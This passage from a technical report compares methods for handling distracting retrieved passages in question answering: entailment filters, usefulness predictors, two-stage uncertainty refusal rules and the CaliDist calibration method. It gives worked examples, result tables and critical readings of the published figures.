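The strict filter removes 350 of the 400 near-topic passages, but it also drops 200 gold ones. On average, dropping a gold passage lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 40%, while dropping a near-topic passage raises it by 30 percentage points. Dropping a gold passage is worse than letting a near-topic one through, and the loose filter does better overall.

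Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Its overconfidence is then 0.28 without a filter, 0.24 with the loose filter and 0.27 with the strict one, so filtering barely improves calibration. However, whether an answer came from a passage or the fallback is evidence of whether it is right, and users lose that evidence if the program doesn't show which it was. With the strict filter, answers from a passage are right 79% of the time and fallback answers 40% of the time. If the program reported those two numbers as its confidence, calibration would be perfect on average. The AUROC of this signal would be 0.68 with the strict filter and 0.62 with the loose one, so the strict filter gives a better warning of wrong answers, though it produces fewer right ones.

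### Why near-topic passages get through

Off-topic text is easy to reject. On Natural Questions, Yoran and colleagues found that 97% of random passages had an entailment probability below one third, and fewer than 1% were above two thirds. Of the low-ranked search results, 69% were below one third and 21% were above two thirds. Some of that 21% must have contained the answer, but on average these passages raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

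The model's wrong answers often come from the passage, which makes them harder to catch. When a low-ranked result turned a right answer wrong, the wrong name appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages. To reject such an answer, an entailment model has to detect that the passage mentions the name in another role. If the passage states the wrong answer outright, as when a page gives Lincoln's birth year as 1811, even a perfect entailment model will accept the answer because the passage supports it.

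Rerankers have a similar weakness. Amiraz and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by telling a model to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

They calculated this for seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant passages that the search engine ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect among the top few results. A reranker moves gold passages up, but it also moves up the irrelevant passages that look most like an answer.

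The distracting effect can't serve as a filter by itself. A model should rarely decline to answer when given a gold passage, so gold passages and the worst distractors both score close to 1. Amiraz and colleagues could tell them apart only because they knew the correct answers.

### Predicting whether a passage will help

An entailment model judges whether a passage supports an answer, not whether a particular language model will answer correctly after reading it. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained the small model behind their passage score to predict the second. To make the training data, they gave the language model a question with one passage at a time, marked its answer and calculated a usefulness score:

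usefulness = (accuracy + entailment) ÷ 2

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and entailment is a number between 0 and 1. A passage that leads to a right answer without stating that answer scores about 0.5, but the 2023 filter would have rejected it. The small model learned to rank the more useful of two passages higher and to predict whether the answer would be right.

One example question is who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire. Gemma 2 9B answered correctly from the first passage, which names Linda Davis. It answered Ronnie Dunn and Trisha Yearwood from two passages about Reba's album of duets. The predictor gave those two passages low scores of −3.94 and −3.91.

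The language model's own accuracy was an important part of the training signal. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata ranked the training passages by entailment alone, average AUROC across three models fell from about 0.80 to 0.72 on development questions.

The highest passage score for a question can also be used to decide whether the model should answer it. Gemma 2 27B got 65% of all test questions right, and 74% when it answered only the 80% of questions with the best scores. These figures imply that it would have got about 29% of the rejected questions right, so the predictor mostly rejected questions the model would have got wrong, but also some it would have got right. Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, got 68% right on its best-scoring 80%, which is higher than the 27B model's accuracy on all questions.

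Filtering passages with the predictor improved accuracy when the input had room for only a few. With all ten retrieved passages, Gemma 2 9B answered 67% of questions correctly, whatever the order. With only five, three or one, it was more accurate using the predictor's top passages than the search engine's.

Scores such as −3.94 aren't probabilities. The sigmoid function, the usual way to convert them, would turn −3.94 into 0.02, but researchers would still have to check such values against the share of right answers. The study's main measures, AUROC and accuracy on the best-scored questions, depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't provide this check. Another limit is that each language model and each set of questions needed its own predictor, trained on thousands of marked answers.

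### Comparing the two answers

A program can also skip the judge and compare the answers with and without passages. In the invented test of 100 questions with a distractor, the model was right both times on 55 and wrong both times on 15. Suppose the two wrong answers are the same on 9 of those 15. The two answers then agree on 64 questions, and 86% of those are right. They differ on the other 36, where the closed-book answer is right 25 times and the answer with the distractor 5 times.

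Agreement between the answers with and without the passage is therefore a useful signal. When they differ, the closed-book answer is the better choice here only because every question came with a distractor, and with gold passages it would usually be the worse choice.

Zhou and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to make the choice. Their rule has two stages:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty without passages, U₀, and with them, U₁. Compare U₀ with one threshold, to judge whether the model knows the answer by itself, and the change U₁ − U₀ with another, to judge what the passages contributed.
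2. If these comparisons class the question as unknown, refuse when the uncertainty is above a third threshold. Otherwise answer, with or without the passages.

The two-stage rule refuses only when neither the model nor the passages seem to have the answer, while simple thresholding, the baseline, refuses whenever the uncertainty is too high. The table compares the two methods for Qwen2.5-7B with ten near-topic passages. Two of the models are the further-trained versions from Zhou and colleagues' earlier experiments.

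| Model | Overall accuracy: simple | Overall accuracy: two-stage | Over-refusal: simple | Over-refusal: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.437 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.282 |
| Trained on near-topic passages, refusing unknown questions | 0.673 | 0.729 | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Trained on gold passages, never refusing | 0.683 | 0.697 | 0.243 | 0.106 |

The two-stage rule did better than simple thresholding for all three models. Simple thresholding raised the untuned model's overall accuracy from 0.290 to 0.437, but only by making the model refuse 77% of the questions it should have answered.

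The gain probably overstates how well the rule would work in practice. Every passage in this test was useless, so the best policy was to ignore them all, and the untuned model already scored 0.427 without passages or thresholds. A fairer comparison would apply a refusal threshold to the closed-book answers, but the published table doesn't include that comparison. Zhou and colleagues also chose the thresholds by searching a development set for the best values. If that set also contained only useless passages, the search would favor thresholds that discard passages, and a real system using them would lose some of its gold passages.

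The published figures for the untuned model are also hard to reconcile. Under the two-stage rule, it refused 28.2% of the questions it should have answered and got 10.4% wrong, which leaves 61% right. That would be about 93 of the 152 such questions in the earlier test. But the table also gives an F1 score of 0.240, which combines the precision and recall of the answers. Together with the overall accuracy, this score implies that the model answered only about 23 of 300 questions correctly. The test may have differed from the earlier one, or one of the figures may be wrong, so the size of the drop in over-refusal is uncertain.

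Zhou and colleagues write that the rule gives better calibrated confidence, but the table lists only accuracy and refusal measures. The rule may also fail because a distractor can lower uncertainty just as a passage that supplies the answer does. In the apples example, semantic entropy fell from 0.61 to 0.33 when Liz's peaches led nearly every sample to 16. If the threshold for U₀ is 0.7, the program keeps the right answer, 12. If it is 0.5, the program treats the question as one the model can't answer by itself, treats the drop of 0.28 as a sign that the extra sentence helped, and returns 16.

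### CaliDist: distractors as a test

A program can also add distractors on purpose, to find out how firmly the model holds its answer. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, do this for tasks with a fixed set of options. Their program asks the question normally, then asks again once or more for each option the model did not choose, with a hint that favors that option. The hint has one of three styles:

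- An assertion claims that a source such as Wikipedia gives the other option as the answer.
- A probe asks the model whether the answer could be the other option.
- Sample corruption puts the hint inside the text that the model has to judge.

In this report's terms, these hints are misleading context. If the first answer was wrong, one of them points to the right option.

The program calculates two quantities from the k extra answers. The first, μ, is the share of answers that changed, weighted by the confidence of the new answers. The second, δ, is how far average confidence moved from the original confidence p:

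μ = (1 ÷ k) × Σ [answer j changed] × pⱼ

δ = |p − average of the pⱼ|

It combines them into a reliability score, rescales the score to a range from 0 to 10, and multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

reliability = (1 − μ) ÷ (δ + ε)

new confidence = p × 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (λ − α)))

ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, λ is the rescaled reliability, and α and β are constants that Jawad and Caragea fitted on 200 labeled questions by minimizing the Brier score. The method doesn't change the model's answer, so accuracy stays the same. Since the factor is at most 1, the method can lower confidence but can't raise it.

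Suppose the apples problem has three options, 12, 10 and 16, and the model first answers 12 with confidence 0.9. The program adds a hint for 10 and then one for 16. If the model keeps 12 both times, with confidence 0.88 and 0.84, then μ is 0, δ is 0.04 and the reliability is 25. If it instead keeps 12 with confidence 0.7 after the first hint but switches to 16 with confidence 0.8 after the second, then μ is 0.4, δ is 0.15 and the reliability is 4.

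However, the formula can give a high score to an answer that the model keeps abandoning. Suppose the model abandons 12 both times, with confidence 0.90 and 0.91. Then μ is 0.905 and δ is 0.005, so the reliability is 19, almost as high as for the answer that never changed. Jawad and Caragea argue that the score collapses toward zero as μ approaches 1, however stable the confidence is. This is wrong when δ is small, because the score divides by δ. This report is most concerned with models whose confidence stays high when a distractor changes their answer, and those models would produce a small δ.

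Even so, Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE fell from 23% to 7% when they tested six models on seven sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 1,000 questions from each set. The table gives averages for four of the models, with a range over the three styles of hint. From top to bottom, the four signals cover seven, three, five and three datasets.

| Confidence signal | Model | ECE before | ECE with CaliDist |
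|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.041–0.045 |
| Token probability | Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.038–0.052 |
| Token probability | GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | 0.028–0.041 |
| Token probability | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | 0.043–0.051 |
| Verbal | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.180 | 0.095–0.100 |
| Verbal | Qwen3-8B | 0.148 | 0.063–0.080 |
| Verbal | GPT-4o-mini | 0.119 | 0.109–0.122 |
| Verbal | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.127 | 0.123–0.130 |

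With token probabilities, CaliDist cut ECE by 70% or more for all four models. With verbal confidence, it helped the two open models but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. One possible reason is that models output round numbers, so δ is often exactly zero and the reliability score becomes very large. The paper says CaliDist beat the open models' unadjusted verbal confidence in every setting, but its results include exceptions, such as Qwen3 on HellaSwag, where ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.035.

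Part of the gain comes from fitting α and β on labeled questions, which lowers confidence overall. Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, using one constant and no extra model calls. For Llama, it reached an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.182. CaliDist's Brier score was 0.180 to 0.181, so the hints improved that score by almost nothing. For Qwen3, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.263 to 0.241. This is surprisingly little, since Abbasli and colleagues used it to cut another Qwen model's ECE to 0.016. The comparison may therefore be too favorable to CaliDist.

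The better evidence for the hints is that they improved the ranking of answers. AUROC for Qwen3 rose on all four datasets reported, for example from 0.61 to 0.71 on a set of Yahoo questions and from 0.70 to 0.78 on a common-sense test. Jawad and Caragea also found that answers with low μ were usually right more than 80% of the time, and that accuracy fell sharply as μ rose.

The main experiments used questions that contained no distractors, so they don't show whether CaliDist detects wrong answers caused by a distractor. It might, since a model that answered 16 because of the peaches could return to 12 when a hint suggests it. The open models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't settle whether larger models change their answers too rarely for the hints to be informative.

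### The cost, and what happens when the closed-book answer is wrong

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. The table counts the calls each method makes for a question that takes one search, assuming five passages for the predictor and for semantic entropy.

| Method | Answers from the language model | Calls to smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment filter with fallback | 2 | 1 |
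| Passage-usefulness predictor | 1 | 5 |
| Two-stage rule, 16 samples per condition | 32 | none |
| CaliDist, one hint per option | one per option | none |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | up to 45 |

The predictor takes the least compute to run, but it needs training first. CaliDist needs three answers for a question with three options and ten for one with ten. The sampling methods that Jawad and Caragea compared with CaliDist used 15 answers and had higher ECE.

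Each method handles a distractor best when the closed-book answer is right, and fails in its own way when it is wrong.

When the entailment filter falls back on a closed-book answer that is wrong, it gives the user no warning. On 2WikiMQA, where the closed-book score was 32, a fallback would usually give a wrong answer. The filter still prevents the model from copying a distractor, but in these cases the user gets a different wrong answer, stated just as confidently.

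The two-stage rule depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If the model repeats the same wrong answer in all 16 samples, U₀ is zero and the first stage classes the question as known. The program can then ignore a gold passage that would have corrected the mistake. Ma and colleagues found that unanimous closed-book answers are often wrong.

CaliDist has the same weakness when a model has learned a wrong answer thoroughly. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may keep that answer whatever hint it is given, including a hint for Canberra. CaliDist then gives the model a high reliability score and leaves its confidence in "Sydney" high.

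The usefulness predictor works better when the passages are useless and the model doesn't know the answer, because it scores the passages and never falls back on the closed-book answer. A low score is then the right warning. The predictor is weakest when a misleading passage resembles the useful ones from its training, because the score is then high even though the answer is wrong.

Some questions have no closed-book answer. Lucy's balance is in her notes but not in the model's parameters, so if a filter rejects the notes because of the line about the rent, the fallback answer can only be a guess. The program would have to remove only the sentence about the rent, or tell Lucy to look up the balance.
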